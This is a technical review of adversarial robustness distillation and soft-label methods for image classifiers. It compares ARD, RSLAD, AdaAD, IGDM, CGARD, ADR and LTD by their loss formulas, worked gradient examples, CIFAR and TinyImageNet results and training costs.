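| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(y,s(x+\delta))$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,s^T(x))+\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(t^T(x)\,\Vert\,s^T(x+\delta))$ |
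| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(y,s(x+\delta))$ | $w\,\mathrm{KL}(t^T(x)\,\Vert\,s^T(x+\delta))+(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(s^T(x)\,\Vert\,s^T(x+\delta))$, with $w=t_y(x+\delta)^\beta$ |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x)\,\Vert\,s(x+\delta))$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(t(x)\,\Vert\,s(x))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(t(x)\,\Vert\,s(x+\delta))$ |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x+\delta)\,\Vert\,s(x+\delta))$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(t(x)\,\Vert\,s(x))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(t^T(x+\delta)\,\Vert\,s^T(x+\delta))$ |
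| IGDM | as in the method it extends | that method's loss plus a term that matches input gradients |

The papers print the two arguments of the divergence in different orders. The table puts the teacher first, as Lee and Chung do.

ARD is the closest to PGD-AT. Goldblum and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ by default, which removes the clean term, so the student learns to match its output on the attacked image to the teacher's output on the clean one. The true label is then used only to generate the attack. They used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

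RSLAD, introduced by Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, trains without true labels. It can be understood as TRADES with the teacher's clean prediction replacing both the true label in the clean term and the student's own clean prediction in the robustness term. The attack also changes, to search for the perturbed input on which the student's prediction differs most from the teacher's clean prediction. Zi and colleagues fix the temperature at 1 because they found no further use for it.

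IAD deals with teachers that make mistakes. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as training goes on. The attack follows the student, so the teacher keeps meeting perturbations that nobody trained it to resist. IAD therefore checks how much probability the teacher gives the true class on the attacked image. If that probability is high, the student follows the teacher. If it is low, the student relies more on its own clean prediction, as in TRADES. (SAAD, Lee and Chung's own method, gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain, which is nearly the opposite policy.)

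In all three methods the target is a prediction on the clean image and stays constant while the attack changes the input. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this pushes the student towards a flat response over the whole neighbourhood of the image, which lowers clean accuracy. Ideally, the student would match the teacher at every point in the neighbourhood, but averaging over all those points is infeasible. The paper's method, AdaAD, therefore searches for the point where the two networks' predictions differ most and reduces the difference there. This means the teacher has to process the perturbed image, and the attack needs gradients through both networks.

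The point that AdaAD finds need not be adversarial, since the student and teacher may disagree most where the student is right. Huang and colleagues argue that this allows a larger search radius than other methods can use. However, the formula gives zero loss for an image that fools both networks in the same way, so AdaAD cannot correct an error that the student shares with its teacher. For this reason, Huang and colleagues also offer AdaIAD, which adds IAD's weighting.

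Goldblum and colleagues had already tried two of these changes in 2019 and rejected both. Putting the perturbed image through the teacher in the outer loss lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Attacking with the KL divergence instead of cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. They appear to have made each change separately and with a high temperature, whereas AdaAD changes the inner and outer steps together. These differences may explain why the later papers got better results from similar ideas.

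### One training step for one image

This example uses RSLAD on an image of a cat, with the classes cat, dog and truck. The probabilities are invented, but the attack settings are from Zi and colleagues.

1. The teacher classifies the clean image once and returns 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck.
2. The attack starts from the image plus a little random noise and takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 against the student, within the usual 8/255 limit, to raise $\mathrm{KL}(t(x)\|s(x+\delta))$. The student ends up with 0.30 for cat, 0.60 for dog and 0.10 for truck.
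3. The divergence on the attacked image is now about 0.34. Its gradient with respect to the student's logits is simply $s(x+\delta)-t(x)$, or −0.40, +0.35 and +0.05, so training pushes the cat logit up and the other two down.
4. The optimizer combines this with the clean term, averages over a batch of 128 images and updates the student's weights.

Under the rule in step 3, the gradient of a weighted sum of divergences is the student's prediction minus the weighted average of the targets, so choosing a method amounts to choosing a target for the attacked image. Suppose the teacher gives 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07 on the attacked image and the student gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on the clean one. The targets below assume the same perturbation for every method, a temperature of 1, no clean terms and $\beta=1$, with the student's clean prediction treated as a constant.

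| Method | Target for cat | Target for dog | Target for truck | Push on the cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.70 |
| IAD | 0.745 | 0.205 | 0.05 | +0.445 |
| ARD, RSLAD | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| AdaAD | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | +0.25 |

PGD-AT trains a network to have full confidence in the correct class on an image that has just fooled it. AdaAD instead trains a small student to match the confidence of a larger, robust network on that same image, which is a more realistic goal for a student of its size.

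### Matching gradients as well as outputs

Two networks can agree at one point and still respond differently to small changes around it. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, wanted the student to copy the teacher's input gradient, the rate at which its outputs change with each pixel value. They found that matching gradients directly was ineffective, so they inferred the gradients from outputs. Let $f$ be a network's output vector and $J$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. If the network is nearly linear close to $x$, then

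$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta,\qquad f(x-\delta)\approx f(x)-J\delta,$$

and subtracting gives $f(x+\delta)-f(x-\delta)\approx 2J\delta$. Their module, IGDM, computes this difference for both networks and adds a penalty on the discrepancy:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{base}} + \gamma\, D\big(f_s(x+\delta)-f_s(x-\delta),\ f_t(x+\delta)-f_t(x-\delta)\big).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the outer loss of any method in the table above, $\gamma$ is a weight, and $D$ measures distance, for example with an L2 norm or a KL divergence. Each training step matches the student's gradient to the teacher's only along $\delta$, but $\delta$ changes throughout training, so the student learns the teacher's response in many directions.

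The approximation requires a nearly linear network. Lee and colleagues added random noise of size 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and found that the linear formula missed between 1.2% and 1.6% of the output for three robust teachers. This error stayed small in students during adversarial training but kept growing during ordinary training. Random noise is a lenient test because an attack looks for directions in which the network behaves badly, so the error along $\delta$ could be larger.

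On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student, IGDM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.49% to 50.20% when added to ARD, from 52.13% to 53.10% with RSLAD, and from 52.88% to 54.02% with AdaIAD. The gains on CIFAR-100 were larger. Adding IGDM to plain PGD-AT there raised accuracy from 18.86% to 29.16%. This beat the 28.06% of AdaAD without IGDM, even though the labels were still hard. So on that dataset, the way a robust teacher's outputs change was at least as useful to the student as the outputs themselves.

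The CIFAR-10 gain has not held up well. When Lee and Chung repeated the comparison with the same type of teacher and student, IGDM raised AdaAD by only 0.21 points, from 53.24% to 53.45%. Hongsin Lee is the first author of both papers, so bias against IGDM is unlikely to explain the smaller gain. On CIFAR-100, with a different teacher, Lee and Chung still found a gain of 1.7 points.

### CGARD: separate examples for student and teacher

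AdaAD runs both networks on the same perturbed image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, let the two inputs differ. Their method, CGARD, searches for an image $a$ that is hard for the student and an image $b$ that suits the teacher, both within 8/255 of $x$:

$$\max_{a,b}\ \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(s(a)\|t(b))+\mathrm{KL}(t(b)\|s(a))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}(y,t(b))\le \mathrm{CE}(y,t(x)).$$

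The constraint means that the teacher must give the true class at least as much probability on $b$ as on the clean image. Both images start next to $x$ and take ten gradient steps together. If a step breaks the constraint, CGARD resets $b$ to the clean image and continues. The outer step then minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(t(b)\|s(a))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(t(a)\|s(a)),\qquad \alpha=0.7.$$

The second term is the adversarial part of AdaAD's loss, and the first adds a more confident prediction from the teacher. If the teacher in the cat example gave probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03 on $b$, the target for cat would be $0.3\times0.85+0.7\times0.55=0.64$, between the targets of AdaAD and RSLAD.

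Li and colleagues justify the favourable image with a bound. If no logit of the teacher can change by more than $L$ times the L-infinity size of a perturbation, then changing the teacher's correct decision at $b$ takes a perturbation of at least

$$\frac{-\log\big(e^{\mathrm{CE}(y,t(b))}-1\big)}{2L}.$$

A lower cross-entropy therefore guarantees a larger safe distance for the teacher. But the bound is positive only when the teacher assigns the true class a probability above one half, and it applies to the teacher's stability at $b$, not the student's at $a$. The bound is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the student will benefit.

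The AutoAttack results are small gains, all in the same direction. Li and colleagues reproduced the earlier methods themselves, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher.

| Dataset and student | Teacher | Best earlier method compared | CGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 54.33% | 52.02% (AdaAD) | 52.46% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 54.33% | 50.28% (RSLAD) | 50.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 29.19% | 28.00% (RSLAD) | 28.49% |
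| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 29.19% | 26.94% (RSLAD) | 27.66% |

On CIFAR-10, CGARD's clean accuracy was about one point lower than that of the method it beat. With a ResNet-18 student, either half of the outer loss alone gave about 51.8%, slightly less than AdaAD, so the improvement depends on using both halves. Finding $b$ first and then attacking the student against that fixed target gave 51.01%.

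Li and colleagues give one figure per setting and no measure of spread. In Lee and Chung's CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18 students, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy across three training runs ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 points. Any one of these gains could therefore be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain all four. The comparison also leaves out IGDM.

### Current scores side by side

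Three papers report AutoAttack results for most of these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student. All three use a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, but each teacher was trained with a different method.

| Method | Zi and colleagues, 2021 | Lee and Chung | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 53.08% | 56.94% | 54.33% |
| PGD-AT, no teacher | 45.83% | 40.85% | 48.04% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 49.23% | 46.46% | 47.63% |
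| ARD | 49.19% | 50.82% | 50.01% |
| IAD | 49.10% | 50.55% | 50.10% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 52.21% | 51.49% |
| AdaAD | – | 53.24% | 52.02% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | – | 53.45% | – |
| CGARD | – | – | 52.46% |

RSLAD beats ARD by 1.4 to 2.3 points in all three columns, which is good evidence that its changes help. IAD stays within 0.3 points of ARD, so its weighting seems to contribute almost nothing here. However, the original IAD experiments used a teacher and student of the same size, and these experiments don't.

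AdaAD's lead over RSLAD is less certain. Huang and colleagues reported 54.23% for a ResNet-18, but neither reproduction reached that, perhaps because the teacher or search radius differed. AdaAD scored below RSLAD in Li and colleagues' other three settings, including by 1.4 points for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100.

The baselines vary more than the distillation methods do. PGD-AT's scores range over seven points, probably because of different training recipes and checkpoints. ARD therefore looks more than four points better than TRADES in Lee and Chung's results but no better in those of Zi and colleagues, who used the best checkpoint for every method. Li and colleagues include a useful baseline, a ResNet-18 trained directly with squeeze training, the method that produced their teacher. It scored 50.01%, the same as ARD and about two and a half points below CGARD. These margins also depend on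 the teacher. With the most robust teacher that Lee and Chung tried, every earlier method in the table fell below TRADES, a case of robust saturation.

### Distilling from a robust teacher on clean images

ARD combines a robust teacher with an attack on the student during training. Goldblum and colleagues tested what the teacher can do without that attack by training students to match a teacher on clean images only, then evaluating them with PGD-20. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest because PGD-20 is too lenient. The TRADES teacher in the table below scores 56.61% under PGD-20 and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

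| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student | Clean-image distillation | ARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 0.0% | 44.61% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 40.13% | 51.21% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD-AT | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 5.46% | – |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 21.69% | 50.42% |
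| WideResNet-34-10, PGD-AT (CIFAR-100) | 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 1.30% | 27.64% |

Students distilled from the robust ResNet-18 kept most of its robustness without training on adversarial examples. Students distilled from the larger WideResNets kept much less, although those teachers were more robust, and on CIFAR-100 almost no robustness transferred. ARD worked with every teacher Goldblum and colleagues tried.

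The students' clean accuracy may help explain the failures. The MobileNetV2 that learned from the PGD-AT WideResNet reached 92.49% on clean CIFAR-10 images, eight points above its teacher, so it clearly had not copied the teacher's behaviour in general. A plausible explanation is that the WideResNet assigned probabilities close to 1 to the correct classes of its training images. Its soft labels would then have contained little more than the true labels, and the student would have learned roughly what an ordinary network learns.

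In another experiment that fits this, Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels a small weight in the loss of the MobileNetV2 that had reached 38.21% robust accuracy with the ResNet-18 teacher. Robust accuracy fell to 28.36% at a weight of 1% and to 9.65% at 5%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%. The temperature mattered far less, and any value from 10 to 100 gave about the same result.

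Random crops and flips raised that student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, presumably because they showed it the teacher's behaviour at more points. Adding adversarial examples made on the teacher raised it only to 38.33%. ARD reached 50.22% with the same teacher and student, so the student benefits from attacks on its own current weaknesses but hardly at all from attacks on the teacher.

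The experiments with a MobileNetV2 student and a ResNet-18 teacher vary whether the teacher is robust and whether the student trains on attacked images. With an ordinary teacher and clean images, robust accuracy is zero. It rises to 38.21% with a robust teacher alone, 44.61% with the attack alone, and 50.22% with both (ARD). A robust teacher therefore adds 38.21 points without the attack but only 5.6 with it. The interaction term is $50.22-44.61-38.21+0=-32.6$ points, so most of the robustness the teacher provides is robustness the attack would have produced anyway. The more relevant baseline is a MobileNetV2 trained adversarially without a teacher, which scored 46.90%. ARD improves on that by 3.3 points, while adversarial training with an ordinary teacher falls 2.3 points below it.

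Goldblum and colleagues also reported students more robust than their teachers, such as the ResNet-18 at 51.21% whose teacher had 44.46%. This result is largely due to a weak teacher. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 was less accurate and less robust than their adversarially trained MobileNetV2, which has about a fifth as many parameters. In Li and colleagues' recent comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD-AT reached 51.53% under 20 steps of PGD, making it about as robust as the 2019 student. Under AutoAttack, Li and colleagues still found a modest gain from ARD on MobileNetV2, with 48.67% for ARD, 46.51% for TRADES and 45.11% for PGD-AT.

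### MixACM: transferring features without an attack

Clean-image distillation might do better if the student copied more than the teacher's final output. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, match intermediate features instead. A convolutional network processes an image in channels, each of which responds to some pattern, and earlier research had found that adversarial examples activate channels that clean images rarely activate. MixACM takes the largest value in each channel as a measure of how active the channel is, which gives a vector $a$ for each block of layers. It scales these vectors to length 1 and penalizes the difference between student and teacher:

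$$\Big\|\frac{a_t}{\|a_t\|_2}-\frac{a_s}{\|a_s\|_2}\Big\|_2^2.$$

The loss sums this over all blocks, then adds an ordinary classification loss and a divergence between the two networks' softened outputs. The student trains on mixtures of images, $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$, with labels mixed in the same proportion (a technique called mixup), and never on adversarial examples.

Two theorems motivate the design. The first bounds the student's robust test error by a sum that includes twice its adversarial training loss and a multiple of its worst-case distance from the teacher. The second shows that losses on mixup images can replace such worst-case losses, so training needs no attack. But the second theorem applies only to two-class problems with fully connected networks and a teacher that has the same structure as the student, under further assumptions, so it does not cover a ResNet with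 ten classes. The bound in the first theorem also gives no information once the adversarial loss, which lies between 0 and 1, reaches one half.

Awais and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than leading robust models on CIFAR-10 and comparable robustness. Lee and Chung think methods of this type inherently sacrifice robustness for speed, but they did not test MixACM. The results above give some support to their view, since a student that learns only from clean images has no loss term that exposes its own weaknesses.

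### Training cost

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training, which Awais and colleagues put at about seven times that of ordinary training. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar gap when training a MobileNetV2 on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Adversarial training took 41.09 hours, ARD 41.06 hours and clean-image distillation 5.13 hours. ARD adds almost no time to adversarial training because the teacher's predictions on clean images don't depend on the attack and can even be computed in advance. Training the teacher takes extra time, but one teacher can serve many students.

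ARD can be made faster, but with some loss of robustness. Fast-ARD uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights. It took 5.15 hours to train and reached 37.07% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 21.69% for clean-image distillation with the same teacher and 50.42% for full ARD. Cutting the attack from ten steps to four lowered ARD's robust accuracy to 46.49% and raised its clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.28%.

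Training takes much longer when the attack involves the teacher. Lee and Chung timed the methods on an A6000 card, and the third column converts those speeds to total time for the usual 200 epochs.

| Method | Epochs per hour | Time for 200 epochs | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 17.76 | 11 hours | 4.7 GB |
| IAD, RSLAD | 10.93 | 18 hours | 4.7 GB |
| AdaAD | 1.23 | 163 hours | 26.8 GB |
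| AdaAD with IGDM | 1.17 | 171 hours | 26.8 GB |

Training with AdaAD takes about nine times as long as with RSLAD, for a gain of at most one point in the CIFAR-10 comparisons above. We would expect a slowdown of this order, because AdaAD needs the teacher's gradient at every attack step and a forward pass through a WideResNet-34-10 takes about 12 times as many operations as one through a ResNet-18. RSLAD looks like the better choice for most purposes.

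Lee and Chung avoid much of the slowdown with a linear approximation. They compute the teacher's gradient once, at the clean image, and use it to estimate how the teacher's output changes as the attack alters the image. This makes training almost four times as fast as AdaAD, though it needs about as much memory. Li and colleagues give no training times for CGARD, but its search also requires the teacher's gradient at each of ten steps, so training probably takes at least as long as with AdaAD.

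## Why a teacher's soft labels can help adversarial training

Part of a teacher's benefit to adversarial training does not depend on its size. Several methods take soft labels from a network no larger than the student, or from the student itself, and still beat training on hard labels. The usual explanation is that soft labels reduce robust overfitting, which they do, but early stopping is simpler and avoids most of the same damage. In the one experiment that separates the effect of softening from that of the teacher, labels softened without a teacher also give more than half of the remaining gain.

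### How much robustness is lost late in training

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust test accuracy throughout PGD-AT training. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still decreasing. The drop was 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet, where the perturbation limit was 4/255.

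Robust accuracy can fall late in training while clean accuracy rises, so tracking clean accuracy won't reveal the drop. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Between the best checkpoint and the last, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.81% to 43.19% while clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 83.77%.

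Rice and colleagues tried the standard methods for reducing overfitting. Larger networks reached higher peak robust accuracy but still declined afterwards, and smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak without preventing the decline. Penalizing large weights, masking out patches of the image, and mixup all did worse at the end of training than early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on held-out images. With 1,000 images held out, early stopping gave a small ResNet 53.1% robust accuracy, almost matching the 53.3% from the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

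They also found that early-stopped PGD-AT reached 57.7% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES with the same architecture, and concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements on PGD-AT. AutoAttack results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. When both methods use early stopping, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES beats one trained with PGD-AT by 1.3 points in Wu and colleagues' experiments and by 3.1 points in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels* (Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, 2024). Since TRADES already uses soft targets, its lead is a first hint that soft targets help in a way early stopping doesn't.

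### Why hard labels keep pushing

The cross-entropy between a label $y$ and the student's probabilities $s$ is $-\sum_i y_i \log s_i$. Writing $s$ as a softmax of the logits $z$ turns this into

$$-\sum_i y_i z_i + \log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = s_i - y_i.$$

As in distillation, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the target probability, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. Suppose the student's output for an attacked image of a cat is 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The table compares three labels for this image.

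| Label | Cat, dog, truck | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1, 0, 0 | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 |
| Uniformly smoothed | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, +0.1, −0.1 |
| Soft label equal to the output | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The student already classifies this image correctly under attack, but training on the one-hot label keeps raising the cat logit. This would stop only if the student gave cat a probability of 1, which would take an infinite logit gap. If features that generalize can't support that much confidence, the network can still lower its loss by fitting details specific to that image. The next attack undoes some of this progress, and training raises the logit again. Over many epochs, the network memorizes its training images, which doesn't help it classify test images.

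The matching soft label gives no push at all. Its cross-entropy is actually higher, about 0.90 compared with 0.51 for the one-hot label, but the student can't reduce it any further. A soft label still corrects real mistakes. If the attack moved the student to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the gradient would be −0.3, +0.3 and 0. It can also lower the student's confidence, which a one-hot label never does. (Some images stay out of the student's reach throughout training, and how soft the teacher's labels are on those images becomes important with very robust teachers.)

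Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, instead describe the problem as label noise, because the attacked image keeps the clean image's label even though the attack has changed how the image looks. "Noise" is a slightly odd word, since a person would still give the attacked image the same label. But the gradient is the same whether the label is wrong or merely unattainable, and the remedy in both accounts is a softer target.

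Wu and colleagues' comparison of network outputs also supports softer targets. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 gave similar outputs for clean and attacked images and was unsure about most of them, especially those it misclassified. An ordinary network was confident on both kinds of image. Even a robust network therefore falls far short of a target of full confidence on attacked images.

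### Self-distillation and weight averaging

In self-distillation, the teacher has the same architecture as the student or is an earlier version of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used it to reduce robust overfitting. Their student learns from two pretrained teachers, one trained adversarially and the other on clean images. The teachers' soft labels smooth the student's logits, and averaging the student's weights over the course of training smooths the weights. They tested the method on five datasets with PGD-AT, TRADES and FGSM training, and used transfer attacks to check for gradient masking.

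Combining an adversarially trained self-teacher with a clean teacher and weight averaging almost closes the gap between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10, as Dong and colleagues confirm with AutoAttack on a version of ResNet-18. This result doesn't show which part is responsible. Chen and colleagues found the clean teacher and weight averaging essential, but Dong and colleagues found that a tuned self-teacher could curb robust overfitting by itself. They chose the temperature and the mix of soft and hard labels automatically, with a method similar to the one used to calibrate a network's confidence. When they changed the weight-averaging settings, the original combination no longer prevented overfitting reliably, but the version with the tuned self-teacher still did.

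In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), weight averaging makes the network more robust but does not prevent overfitting, since robust accuracy still declines after the learning rate drops. The soft labels are therefore the more likely cause of the reduced overfitting in Chen and colleagues' method.

### ADR: the student's own average as teacher

Wu and colleagues' method, Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), needs no trained teacher. The teacher is a running average of the student's weights, updated after every training step:

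$$\theta_t \leftarrow 0.995\,\theta_t + 0.005\,\theta_s.$$

This average covers roughly the last 200 updates, or half an epoch on CIFAR-10. ADR softens the teacher's prediction on the clean image at temperature $T$ and mixes it with the one-hot label $y$:

$$\tilde y = r_x\,t^T(x) + (1-r_x)\,y,\qquad r_x = r - \big(\max_i t_i^T(x) - t_y^T(x)\big),$$

with $r_x$ kept between 0 and 1. The correction to $r$ is zero when the teacher is right and grows with the size of its mistake. Take an invented case in which the softened teacher gives 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck on an image of a cat, and $r=0.8$. Without the correction, the label would be 0.44, 0.48 and 0.08, with dog on top. The correction lowers $r_x$ to 0.5 and the label becomes 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. A little algebra shows that the true class always stays on top as long as $r$ is below 1.

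During training on CIFAR-10, $r$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and $T$ falls from 2.5 to 2, so the labels depend more on the teacher as it improves. These labels replace the true ones in both the attack and the weight update. ADR adds one forward pass per step, which lengthened a ResNet-18 epoch from 81 to 83 seconds.

Adding ADR to early-stopped PGD-AT raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.95% to 26.87% on CIFAR-100. Over five CIFAR-10 runs, average accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 52.60% to 54.91%, with standard deviations below 0.2, so chance does not plausibly explain the gain. The gain is smaller under AutoAttack, the stricter test. The first of the five runs gained 2.33 points under PGD-100 and appears to be the run that gained 1.57 under AutoAttack, since the clean accuracies match.

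Soft labels also help less when combined with other methods that smooth training. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss before each update, which steers training towards solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with both weight averaging and AWP.

| Dataset and base method | Without ADR | With ADR | Change |
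|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 50.72% | 51.18% | +0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 51.25% | 50.59% | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 27.36% | 28.50% | +1.14 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 26.54% | 27.63% | +1.09 |
| TinyImageNet-200, PGD-AT | 19.58% | 20.12% | +0.54 |
| TinyImageNet-200, TRADES | 17.66% | 19.48% | +1.82 |

ADR interferes in one of the six settings, TRADES on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues argue that TRADES already trains and attacks with soft targets, so a second source of softness adds little. That would explain why the gain disappears but not obviously why there is a loss, although a difference of 0.66 between single runs is small. ADR keeps more of its gain on CIFAR-100, and with TRADES on TinyImageNet-200. Both datasets have many more classes than CIFAR-10, so a soft label can carry more information about which classes resemble each other.

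A better teacher at the start of training didn't help. Wu and colleagues' ADR reached a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.38% from random weights, 50.11% when initialized with a network already trained by PGD-AT, and 49.45% when initialized with an ordinarily trained network.

### LTD: soften the teacher, leave the student alone

Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, start from ambiguous images, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, for which a one-hot label is simply imprecise. Their method, Low Temperature Distillation, trains an ordinary network on clean images and uses its softened outputs in place of the true labels in TRADES:

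$$\mathrm{CE}\big(t^T(x),\,s(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \lambda\approx 6.$$

The teacher has the same architecture as the student but is not robust to attacks. It guides only the student's prediction on the clean image, and the second loss term then extends that prediction to the attacked image. The attack still uses the true label.

LTD divides only the teacher's logits by $T$. The student trains and runs at temperature 1, which avoids the inflated logits of defensive distillation. If the teacher's logit for the correct class exceeds each of the others by 10 and $T=5$, a student that matches the softened label learns a gap of only 2, which it keeps at deployment. Its probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so the attacker still has a usable gradient.

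AutoAttack accuracy improved on all three datasets that Chen and Lee tried. The ImageNet figures use a limit of 4/255.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | With LTD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 53.08% | 55.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 56.17% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 28.86% | 31.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 42.08% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 36.82% |

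The baselines come from RobustBench, so some of these gains may be due to differences in the training recipe. Chen and Lee's temperature ablation, which uses TRADES with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, suggests that much of the first gain is due to those differences.

| Teacher's temperature | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (TRADES, from RobustBench) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
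| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

Chen and Lee note that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's outputs are close to one-hot at a temperature of 1. Training on them should be almost the same as training on the true labels, yet it scores 1.3 points above the published TRADES result. Raising the temperature to 5 adds only another 0.7 points. The softness of the labels may therefore explain about a third of the two-point gain, and the training recipe most of the rest.

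The collapse at $T=15$ shows that keeping the student's temperature fixed does not rule out gradient masking. Chen and Lee report that robust accuracy was almost 100% during training, but that AutoAttack succeeded on every image. The student's clean accuracy was 94.72%, about the same as an ordinary network's, so the adversarial part of the loss apparently no longer had any effect. The teacher's labels are very flat at this temperature. If the correct logit leads each of the nine others by 10, the right class gets a probability of 0.45 at $T=5$ but only 0.18 at $T=15$.

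### Does early stopping give the same benefit?

If soft labels only prevented late overfitting, they would add nothing to a network whose training stopped at its best checkpoint. Wu and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18s at the best and last checkpoints, with and without ADR, so the effects of ADR and early stopping can be compared separately and together.

| Dataset and base method | Neither | ADR only | Early stopping only | Both |
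|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 43.19% | 47.18% | 48.81% | 50.38% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.17% | 50.40% | 50.10% | 51.02% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 19.66% | 24.23% | 24.95% | 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 23.78% | 25.15% | 24.71% | 26.42% |
| TinyImageNet-200, PGD-AT | 15.86% | 18.83% | 18.06% | 19.46% |
| TinyImageNet-200, TRADES | 16.40% | 18.86% | 17.35% | 19.17% |

Combining ADR with early stopping gives the best result in every case, 0.9 to 1.9 points above early stopping alone, so early stopping does not fully explain ADR's benefit. But the benefits of the two methods overlap. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, ADR adds 4.0 points at the end of training and 1.6 at the best checkpoint, an interaction of −2.4. Comparing only final checkpoints would therefore make ADR's gain look more than twice as large.

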